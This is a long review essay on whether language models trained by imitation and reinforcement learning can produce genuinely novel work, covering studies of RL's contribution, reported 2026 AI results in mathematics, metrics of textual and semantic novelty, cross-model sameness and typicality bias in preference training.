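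The base models may also have imitated other models, not just people. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that traced the "Alright" opening to Qwen3's training data. If that data includes reasoning by models trained with RL, the base model has learned by imitation what another model learned by RL. Anyone comparing the base model with its RL version would then credit imitation with reasoning that RL first produced. This would also explain why "Alright" was so effective, since the word would prompt the model to continue in the style of a better reasoner.

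### Whether reliable steps add up to a new ability

A model that can do each step of a long problem may still almost never do all of them in a row. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that RL creates new abilities by making the individual steps reliable. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem in 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of attempts. If its success rate on each step rises to 70%, it solves the problem in about 17% of attempts.

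Their experiment used four artificial systems of algebra, including one that works like the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained models by RL on problems with a single operation, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. After training, the models could solve longer problems that they couldn't solve before. Their success rates on these problems correlated with the product of the success rates for the single steps, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96. Some individual skills got worse, as problem B did in the example above.

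Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if the model's chance of solving it is below about 2.3%, roughly the highest rate that is still plausible after 128 failures in a row. A model with a 0.24% success rate lacks the ability by that standard, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, so Yue and colleagues would count it as already having the ability. The two groups could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether RL had added anything.

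The difference matters more for longer problems. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 10% of the time will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, too rarely for anyone to observe. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doesn't think such a change counts as a new path to a solution. He made this objection to a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, which reported that long RL training solved problems the base model never solved. Others still think RL can go further, as the title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) suggests.

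Byrnes is right that no single step is new, but a proof can be new even if a mathematician would recognise every step in it, because the achievement is in finding the sequence. If RL makes a model reliable enough to complete sequences that nobody has written down, the model can produce something new through Wang and colleagues' mechanism alone.

### When good demonstrations come first

RL may add little to a model that has already learned from excellent demonstrations. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model that had to diagnose faults in AI training runs. A program generated the tasks and scored the answers, giving partial credit.

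| Training | Hard tasks | Tasks in an unfamiliar form |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| RL | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RL | 83.0 | 85.8 |

Fine-tuning on 1,200 correct answers raised scores by more than 50 points out of 100. On the task types chosen for the main comparison, reinforcement learning then added 0.22 points on the hard tasks, which could be due to chance, and 0.33 points on the unfamiliar tasks, which was probably a real improvement.

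Sagtani and Garg suggest a reason. Their version of RL samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When all the attempts score the same, it has nothing to reinforce. After fine-tuning, the model got identical scores on all three test attempts at 95 of the 160 hard tasks it hadn't mastered, so its remaining errors were mostly consistent.

The study covers one small model, 60 steps of RL and a single training run. The conditions were also ideal for imitation, because the demonstrations were perfect answers from the program that set the tasks. Nobody can supply such answers to an open problem in mathematics, so the result is weak evidence about what RL contributes there.

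### How much a model owes to imitation

Byrnes argued in 2026 that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation, by which he means pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. He accepts that RL makes a large practical difference, but considers imitation's contribution far larger.

Byrnes bases part of his case on how much information each kind of training provides. A model that learns to predict text gets feedback on every token. An RL attempt may run to thousands of tokens and receive a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit. Byrnes estimates that even if RL used half of the computation in training, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. He gives a made-up example in which imitation takes a model from practically no chance of doing a task to 0.1%, and RL takes it from 0.1% to 90%. If the starting chance is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, imitation doubles it about 322 times and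 RL about ten times.

He also points out that people can still mostly read the models' written reasoning. A reward for correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning readable, so a model transformed by RL should have drifted away from ordinary language. He also cites Venhoff and colleagues, who found that RL mainly teaches a model when to use strategies it already has. That fits what happened with "Wait", though Byrnes warns that such studies, including Yue and colleagues', are old for the field and didn't use the best models.

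Several people replied that bits are a poor measure of importance. One said that knowing which pastry a particular bakery is famous for takes up bits but has almost nothing to do with how a model reasons or what it pursues, whereas a general method of learning might fit into 500 lines of code. Byrnes called this commenter's position reasonable, but added that pretraining shapes a model's goals as well as its knowledge.

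Another person asked why companies would use so much computation on RL if it taught so little. Byrnes answered that nobody knows how to get the same small but valuable change with less computation, except by copying a model that already has it, and copying can't improve the best models. Others noted that more pretraining now brings smaller improvements, and that a success rate of 0.1% is often useless in practice.

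A different objection to the argument from readable reasoning was that a model might write in ordinary language and still have new concepts behind it, just as mathematicians often have insights they can't put into words, then write them up in familiar terms. Byrnes replied that he was denying only a total transformation. If a teenager spends years mastering advanced number theory, her later notes will make no sense to her younger self, even where they are in plain words. He saw nothing comparable in language models after RL, although AlphaZero had overtaken centuries of human thought about chess and Go in days of self-play.

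According to Byrnes, mathematicians who study proofs by language models can fit them into ideas they already have. He compared this to learning a stranger's name rather than spending years on textbooks. His main example was a result on the unit distance conjecture in geometry.

The information argument explains well where a model's knowledge comes from. It is less useful for determining what makes new work possible, because a small change in how a model uses its knowledge could be enough to produce it. His claim about mathematicians is easier to check, and the results of autumn 2026 cast some doubt on it.

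### New mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from an internal model. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on a standard approximation is as hard as solving the problem exactly. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. Her husband, Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

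Proofs in this field often rely on a code, a redundant way of writing down a solution so that spot checks reveal errors. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". It was neither the long code nor the short code, the two she would have recognised, and she called it "some alien craziness". No demonstration of this construction existed for a model to copy, and a vote among experts couldn't have produced it because none of them had proposed it.

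Moshkovitz's judgement was a first impression. She found the paper so badly written that she needed AI help to read it, which may have made the ideas look stranger than they are. She also thought there might still be a proof that uses a more natural code. Aaronson wrote the next day that people seemed to have understood almost none of the 372 proofs yet. But Byrnes's comparison implies that an expert who had spent years on the problem should have been able to fit the construction quickly into ideas she already had, and Moshkovitz couldn't.

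In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently with the help of a suitable classical oracle, a device that answers questions in one step. The model proved that it can. Aaronson says most people in the field expected the opposite.

Matrix multiplication is another case. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes roughly n^ω steps, and mathematicians had tried since the late 1960s to find the smallest possible ω. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident it was 2. In October, OpenAI's AI used a completely different approach from earlier ones to prove that ω is at most 9/4, and in November it proved that ω can't be lower. A model that only predicted those colleagues' opinions would have said 2, much as Cunningham's model would repeat the astronomers' mistaken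 theory about Venus.

Other results were closer to work already under way. One confirmed a conjecture about randomness and computer memory that few had doubted, and another answered a question about quantum circuits that several of Aaronson's colleagues were getting close to answering. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own as rumours of the Unique Games proof spread.

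In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) makes fun of "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase that dismissed language models as machines for repeating text.

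The records for elliptic curves show a more modest kind of novelty. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions it has. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reports that Anthropic's Claude found curves of rank 30 and 31, and notes that humans had needed 18 years for their last advance. Beating the record took Claude days, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. In October, Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li (2026) listed a curve with 32 independent solutions in *Rank ≥ 32*, and a mathematician posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote that they "have the record again".

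Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, described the race as a sign of AI's current limits. The AI-assisted searches behind the records found new curves using a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. The curves are new in the same sense as the unseen chess games and the unwritten stories, although mathematicians badly wanted the curves.

People had chosen the questions in both kinds of case. Byrnes considers it unsettled whether checkable rewards are enough for a model to master a subject arbitrarily far from anything people have thought about, and answers to famous open problems don't settle that.

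### What the companies have disclosed

We can't tell how much imitation, RL and search each contributed to these results without knowing how the models were trained and how they worked on each problem. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also promises ten summaries of the model's reasoning, along with statistics on how many problems it attempted. The announcement doesn't describe the model's training.

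OpenAI says most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), so they probably didn't depend on sampling thousands of separate attempts and keeping the best. They could still have involved search, because an agent that thinks for hours can try and abandon many ideas within one attempt.

The same model's best-known earlier result took far more work. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which had been an open question for roughly 90 years. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it in parallel and had a proof after about 88 hours.

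A list of successes also has to come with the number of failures. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results that had cost less than $2,000 each, Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that the company hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. Such a list would look the same whether each success took one attempt or a hundred, so it doesn't show the difference between pass@1 and pass@100.

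Most of what is known about training comes from older models and passing remarks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei credited the company's 2025 model for olympiad problems to advances in general-purpose RL and in the use of longer thinking time. His colleague Sheryl Hsu told Scientific American that extending the thinking time from minutes to hours had brought surprising gains. OpenAI also attributes GPT-6 Astra's reasoning to RL. The same is plausibly true of the internal model, especially as Lean can turn a correct proof into an automatic reward, but this is unconfirmed.

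OpenAI began training the internal model on 28 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and launched the Navier–Stokes agents about four days later. The Allen Institute needed 47 days to pretrain the much smaller Olmo 3, so even though OpenAI has far more computing power, the August training was probably a further stage for an already pretrained model. It is unknown whether that stage was RL, distillation or fine-tuning on new data.

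The training data are also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge on related problems for almost a year and had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's account of asking OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions. OpenAI told him that the model hadn't looked up user data, and he says the company didn't answer when he asked again about training. No public evidence shows that the drafts were in the training data, but if they were, some of the ideas in the proof could have come from imitation.

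Imitation must deserve some of the credit, because these systems were first trained on human text and use human definitions, theorems and notation throughout. But copying demonstrations can't explain everything, at least for a construction as unfamiliar as the new code. To divide the rest of the credit between RL and search, researchers would have to give the base model the same problems and thousands of attempts, then check every proof with Lean. Yue and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on small models, but outsiders can't run it here without access to the base model.

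## How derivative the output of imitation-trained models is

The new mathematics came from a system with much training beyond imitation, working on problems whose answers a computer could check. People who call language models derivative are usually thinking of stories, slogans and essays. They may mean that a text reuses wording from the training data, recombines existing ideas, or resembles what every other model writes. If a thousand people ask for a metaphor about time, each might get a sentence comparing it to a river, in wording that isn't copied from anything on the web. The idea would still be ancient, and the thousand answers would be nearly the same.

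Recombining known ideas can be creative. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden described three kinds of creativity, one of which, combinational creativity, connects familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, give the example "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Exploratory creativity makes something new within accepted rules, such as a logic puzzle or a mystery plot. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, as geometers did when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

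### Counting borrowed phrases

Borrowed wording is the easiest kind of derivativeness to measure. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, estimated how much of a text someone could assemble from snippets on the web. They define the L-uniqueness of a text x as the share of its words that don't belong to any sequence of L or more words found in a reference collection C:

uniq(x, L) = (1/|x|) Σ 1[no sequence of L or more words containing word k occurs in C]

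Here |x| is the number of words in the text, the sum runs over every word position k, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it isn't. The Creativity Index adds up L-uniqueness over a range of L values.

Take the sentence "At the end of the day lighthouses apologise to ships". Suppose the web contains the first six words in a row, but no sequence of five or more words that includes any of the last four. For L = 5 and L = 6, only the last four of the ten words are unique, so the L-uniqueness is 40%. For L = 7 it is 100%. The index over these three lengths is 0.4 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.8.

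Lu and colleagues used a collection of 900 million web documents to compare published novels, popular modern poems and famous speeches with passages by GPT-3, ChatGPT, Llama 2 Chat and two other models, most of which had instruction or preference training. The human texts scored 52% higher for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches, an average of 66.2%. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference.

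They also compared models before and after preference training, which lowered the index by 30.1% on average. If both averages applied to a model that scored 70 after preference training, it would have scored 100 before, and the human authors would have scored about 116. The averages cover different sets of models, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the borrowed phrasing came from preference training rather than imitation.

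These results come from models that are now old, and the index, which gives a perfect score to a list of random words, has since lost much of its credibility as a measure of creativity. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read short passages closely and judge individual expressions. Half of the main sample came from New Yorker fiction and half from OLMo and the instruction-tuned OLMo-2, open models whose training data the researchers could search. An expression counted as creative if it made sense by itself, fitted its context and seemed novel.

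The study collected 8,618 of these judgements. Among the quarter of expressions with the most novel wording, about 91% of the judgements did not count the expression as creative. One example was GPT-5's description of blessings spoken "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which a reader thought didn't fit its context. But a quarter of the creative expressions, such as the human-written "Even when you're here, you're not here", had less novel wording than average.

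The 91% is less striking given that the writers called only about 7% of all expressions novel. Expressions whose wording was one standard deviation more unusual had roughly twice the odds of being creative. But the more unusual OLMo's and OLMo-2's wording was, the less likely it was to fit the passage, which wasn't true of the human authors' wording.

Two other studies tested the index directly. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that human stories scored higher than stories by language models (0.72 to 0.53, here averaged over values of L). Unconventional solutions to practical problems scored only slightly higher than conventional ones (0.76 to 0.75), and accepted and rejected research papers scored the same. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) asked readers to rate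 100 stories by people and 100 by five recent models, presumably all with instruction tuning. The index had a correlation of 0.07 with the readers' ratings of creativity.

Those readers rated the two sets of stories about equally for originality, at 3.18 out of 5 for the models and 3.13 for the people. In Saakyan and colleagues' study, the odds that professionals judged an expression creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, both of which had extensive further training, as for the New Yorker authors. That part of the study used only five passages per model, so the estimate is imprecise. Tutone and colleagues' human-written stories came from an online forum where anyone can post, which probably explains some of the difference between the studies.

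### Comparing meanings instead of words

A paraphrase of a web page can have a high Creativity Index without containing a new idea. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, therefore compared meanings. They used an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes for a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The novelty of a text is its distance from the closest passage in the training data:

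novelty(y) = min over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

where φ is the embedding and d is a passage in the training collection C. Because new human writing also resembles older writing, the researchers divided each model's similarity score by a typical score for human texts that weren't in the collection. A result of 1 means that the model stays as close to its training data as a person would, and a lower result means that it is more novel.

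The tests covered base and instruction-tuned versions of SmolLM and SmolLM2, with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. When the models continued a long human-written passage, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 was slightly less novel than people. Both stayed closer to their training data when they had no passage to continue. The smaller SmolLM2 models were more novel than the larger ones, perhaps because larger models memorise more.

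Instruction tuning made answers more novel, most clearly in SmolLM2. Davydov and colleagues counted only correct answers here to avoid treating mistakes as novel, but one of their examples shows how hard this is. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base model replied that it isn't harmful and scored 4.88, meaning that its answer was very close to the training data. The tuned model warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51. Its reply was more novel but also more misleading, since the reference answer says that the gum passes through.

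This seems to contradict the 30.1% drop in the Creativity Index after preference training. A model might adopt stock phrases during further training while its content moves away from any single web page. Lu, Sclar and colleagues did find a larger drop for wording than for meaning, though both dropped. The SmolLM models are tiny by current standards, so it is unclear which result applies to the models people use.

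### Planning a punchline in advance

Neither way of measuring novelty explains why an imitator would be unoriginal. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that one cause is learning one token at a time. They tested this with four artificial tasks, in which they could check every output against the training data:

| Task | What the model has to produce | What it loosely resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling Discovery | Two items linked to the same parent, then the parent | A pun whose last word connects two unrelated things |
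| Triangle Discovery | Three items that are all linked to one another | A word game, or a contradiction in a body of knowledge |
| Circle Construction | A shuffled list of links that form a closed loop | A puzzle or plot that works out in the end |
| Line Construction | A shuffled list of links that form a chain | The same, with a different rule |

The discovery tasks are meant to test combinational creativity. The model has to remember a network of links from its training examples and find combinations it hasn't seen. The construction tasks are meant to test exploratory creativity, so the model has to find new patterns that obey a rule. In both, the score is the share of a model's outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. For example, if 40 of 100 outputs copy a training example, 20 break the rule and the other 40 include 15 repeats, the score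 is 25%.

In Sibling Discovery, the natural method is to choose the parent first, as someone inventing the spy joke might start from "sneakers". But the parent comes last in the text, so during next-token training the model sees both siblings before predicting it. The model then only needs to look up what they have in common. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* named this kind of shortcut after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it predicts the parent perfectly, and nothing in training pushes it to choose a parent in advance.

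The model then has to learn the second sibling from the first, which takes far more data. With 10 parents and 100 children each, there are 1,000 parent-child links but around 100,000 ordered pairs of siblings. In general, for m parents with n children each, the model has to learn about m × n² facts instead of m × n. Reversing the text would help in this task, because the parent would then come first, but it wouldn't help in the other three, where no item has to be decided before the rest.

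This claim concerns how efficiently a model learns, not what it could represent. Given enough data, a next-token predictor that minimised its loss exactly would produce whole sequences at the right frequencies, including every valid combination. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the disadvantage to shrink as the training set grows.

The researchers compared next-token training with two ways of learning several tokens together. Teacherless training replaces the earlier tokens of the answer with dummy tokens, so the model can't use them as clues. They mixed this method with next-token training. A diffusion model starts with a fully masked sequence and fills it in over several rounds. Both methods learn only from examples, so they are also forms of imitation.

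The researchers fine-tuned Gemma, a base model with 2 billion parameters, on each of four tasks. Teacherless training raised its scores on all four, almost fivefold on the discovery tasks, mainly because the model copied fewer training examples. A diffusion model with 90 million parameters scored up to five times as high as a GPT-2 of similar size trained on next tokens. Teacherless training helped the small GPT-2 much less than it helped Gemma, or not at all.

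### Randomness at the start

A model also needs some source of variety. Sampling at a temperature above zero adds randomness at every token. That suits a choice between "written" and "burned", but not a joke, whose parts all have to fit one idea. Nagarajan and colleagues tried what they call seed-conditioning, where they put a string of random characters in front of each training example, then gave the trained model new random strings to get new outputs.

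Adding a random string produced varied, original answers even when the model always chose its most probable token. Without a string, the fine-tuned Gemma model almost never succeeded with ordinary temperature sampling. Longer strings generally helped. The researchers suggest that the string lets a model choose one idea at the start instead of processing many at every token, but they say they don't really understand why it works. In two of the tests with GPT-2, the advantage over temperature sampling depended on a common setting that limits the sampler to the 50 most probable tokens. The method also needs special training, and diffusion models didn't benefit from it.

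The tasks are useful because there is no dispute about whether an answer is new. But they test a modest kind of novelty, since every valid answer follows the same rule as the training examples. They don't test transformational creativity or whether anyone would like the result. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models to summarise news articles, multi-token training made the larger models' summaries only slightly more varied at a given quality.

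Nagarajan and colleagues' claim that failure on such simple tasks guarantees failure on harder ones is too strong for models that write out their reasoning first. A model that writes down "sneakers" before it starts the joke has put the parent first, much as writing the intermediate answer helped the model in Abreu and colleagues' imaginary world. Nagarajan's team anticipates this objection, but doubts that a model can search efficiently by writing out candidates one by one when there are very many. Their experiments don't test that, but they do show that the choice of training method can change how much an imitator copies, even when the training examples are the same.

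### Similarity between models

A single user may never notice that a model gives everyone else the same answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models for this kind of repetition and reported 25 in detail, mostly chat models with further training. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and sampled 50 answers per request from each model at a temperature of 1. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8.

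Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. Of the 25 models' metaphors about time, a large group compared it to a river and a smaller group to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these similarities lack a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher because they share a topic and a format. (The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that this isn't a matched baseline.) Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the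 same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In the original study, 61% of all pairs did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

The models repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison suggested. Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at the metaphors for time in answers from 43 of the original models. The river appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in only 3%, with many rarer images making up the rest. In new answers from 15 more recent models, the river's share was 80%. Neither study reports how people answer the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few answers from online workers but left them out because they suspected language models had written most of them. People have compared time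 to a river since antiquity, so the models could be repeating themselves more than people do, or they could be copying people accurately.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, did include people. They gave standard creativity tests to 102 of them and to seven chat or instruction-tuned models from different companies. Originality measures how far an answer is from the prompt or from the other words in the same answer, and variety measures how far one participant's answers are from another's:

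| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variety, models | Variety, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New uses for a common object | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| A chain of word associations | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Judged one at a time, the models were about as original as people, but their answers were much more alike than people's were. The gap narrowed but didn't close when the researchers compared only one-word answers, to rule out similar phrasing. It also didn't close when they told the models to be as bold as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score, though this raised variety in the first test from 0.46 to 0.58. Naming uses for a fork is very different from writing a novel, but this is better evidence of sameness than the time metaphors because it compares the models with people.

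Wenger and Kenett's results don't show that imitation makes models' output less varied than people's. An exact imitator sampled at a temperature of 1 would vary as much as its demonstrators, so models that vary less than people must have departed from exact imitation. Possible causes include errors in learning, the instruction to act as a helpful assistant, and preference training, which can narrow a model's output. Wenger and Kenett tested no base models, so their results can't separate these causes.

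### Transmitting culture and adding to it

The psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik think imitation has a more basic problem than repetitive output. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), they compare language models to writing, print and libraries, which pass on what people have found out but don't find out anything themselves. They think innovation needs contact with the world, so that new evidence can overturn old beliefs. They accept that transmission can produce some novelty, as when many editors shape an encyclopedia article that none of them could have written alone. But they call this interpolation within existing knowledge, and contrast it with inferences that go beyond that knowledge.

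Their main experiment was about tools. Participants had to draw a circle without a compass and could choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is the object people associate with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. As a test of imitation, the researchers also asked which object goes best with a compass, where the expected answer is the ruler. These are the average scores over many such problems:

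| | Picks the associated object when asked what goes together | Picks the object that solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

*Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also describes a machine that lights up when someone puts certain blocks on it. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks lit it up by trying them. Language models given the children's observations in words struggled to draw the same conclusions.

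These results are from 2023, and the models in the table already differed widely. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) points out that GPT-4 scored 9.3 percentage points below the children, who scored 10.5 points below the adults, and that nobody concluded from the second gap that children can't innovate. It also asks whether a high score would reflect causal reasoning or a shortcut that fails when the problem changes slightly.

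Choosing a teapot from three objects is also much easier than thinking of one. *Lomekwi* (2026), a study of whether AI agents discover tools, cites research in which children could use a demonstrated tool years before they could invent a similar one. It treats using and inventing tools as separate skills, and notes that common tests of tool use strongly encourage or even require a model to use a tool. By that distinction, Yiu and colleagues' experiment tested whether a model recognises an innovation, so even a perfect score would have been little evidence that it could come up with one.

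All five models in the tool experiment also had training beyond next-token prediction, so their failures don't show what imitation alone can do. The new code in the Unique Games proof is hard to describe as transmission, but it doesn't refute Yiu and colleagues. They count reinforcement learning among the methods that can seek truth, because such a system acts and learns from the result. A proof checker can likewise show that a model's output is wrong. The argument from Brahe's journal is a stronger objection to their view, because a model might learn regularities that the people who wrote the records never noticed. A fair test would check whether a base model trained on such records had learned something those people didn't know.

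## What training delivers when people prefer novelty

A model that can produce something original may still rarely do so. Suppose 60% of the premises writers invent for ghost stories are conventional, such as a family moving into an old house, 30% are less common and 10% are original. A perfect imitator, sampled at a temperature of 1, offers an original premise 10% of the time. This rate stays the same even if readers prefer original premises, because the demonstrations only record what writers wrote.

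Preference training can raise that share, because its best policy multiplies the imitator's probabilities by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The imitator is six times as likely to choose the conventional premise as the original one. The original premise becomes the more likely choice only if its reward exceeds the conventional premise's by more than β ln 6, or about 1.79β. At β = 1, readers would have to pick the original premise in about 86% of direct comparisons.

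### Judges who favour the familiar

This assumes that judges choose a premise only for its merits. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that judges also favour text because it is familiar, which they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research in which people came to like things they had met before, and took text that was easy to read to be truer and better. Leaving out a noise term, they describe the reward that judges' choices imply as

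r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is how good the answer is, π_ref is the policy before preference training, and α is the strength of the bias. The policy's probability stands in for familiarity, because a model trained on a vast amount of text tends to find familiar text probable. With this reward, the best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

So the bias raises the original probabilities to a power greater than one, just as a low temperature does. If α equals β, the power is two. The table shows what happens to the three premises, first when readers value the original one more than the others by 2β, then when they value all three equally:

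| Premise | Imitator | Original is better, unbiased judges | Original is better, biased judges | All equally good, biased judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 60% | 37% | 69% | 78% |
| Less common | 30% | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Original | 10% | 45% | 14% | 2% |

When the premises are equally good, the bias toward typical answers means the model almost stops producing the original one. Researchers call this kind of narrowing mode collapse, in which the model keeps giving a few typical answers although many others would be as good.

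When readers do prefer the original premise, the bias cancels most of the benefit. To overtake the conventional premise, the original one needs an advantage in true reward of more than 1.79(α + β), which here is 3.58β, twice as much as before. Without the bias, developers could weaken the penalty until almost any real preference would be enough, but the bias keeps the required advantage above 1.79α however weak the penalty is.

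Even with unbiased judges, training can also make the model overuse the original premise. If readers valued that premise more than the others by 4β, the best policy would use it 86% of the time. Almost everyone who asked for a ghost story would then get the same premise, which would soon stop being original. An ordinary reward can't account for this repetition, because a judge who compares two stories at a time never sees the thousands of others the model has written.

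### How strong the bias is

To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from the base model Llama 3.1, and at 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from another base model, GLM 4.5.

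These numbers are better evidence that the bias exists than of its size. Some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for clarity, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may be both more probable and more helpful. Fiction readers might also be more tolerant of the unfamiliar, and HelpSteer isn't a collection of fiction.

We also can't put 0.57 straight into the formula for the best policy, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0057 for the whole. At β = 0.1, the power would be about 1.06 instead of 6.7. Even that power can matter, because the log-probabilities of two long answers can differ by 50 or more. With a gap of 50, it would multiply the odds of the more typical answer over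 the other by about 17. The effect depends heavily on length and on β, so the example with a power of two illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the size of the effect.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training, called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers and the probability of each. If someone asks a model for one joke about coffee, the most typical response is the most typical joke, but if they ask for five jokes with probabilities, the most typical response is a list with some variety. The user can also get more unusual answers by asking for ones with probabilities below a limit such as 10%.

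Verbalized sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did. In one example, the story had to begin with "Without a goodbye". Asked directly, the model wrote three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote stories about a friend who announces by email that he is moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

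People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One at a time | Several at once | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for several at once. Asking the model to state probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no reliable benefit from stating probabilities when models had to list as many answers as possible to simple questions. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked only for a list and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities.

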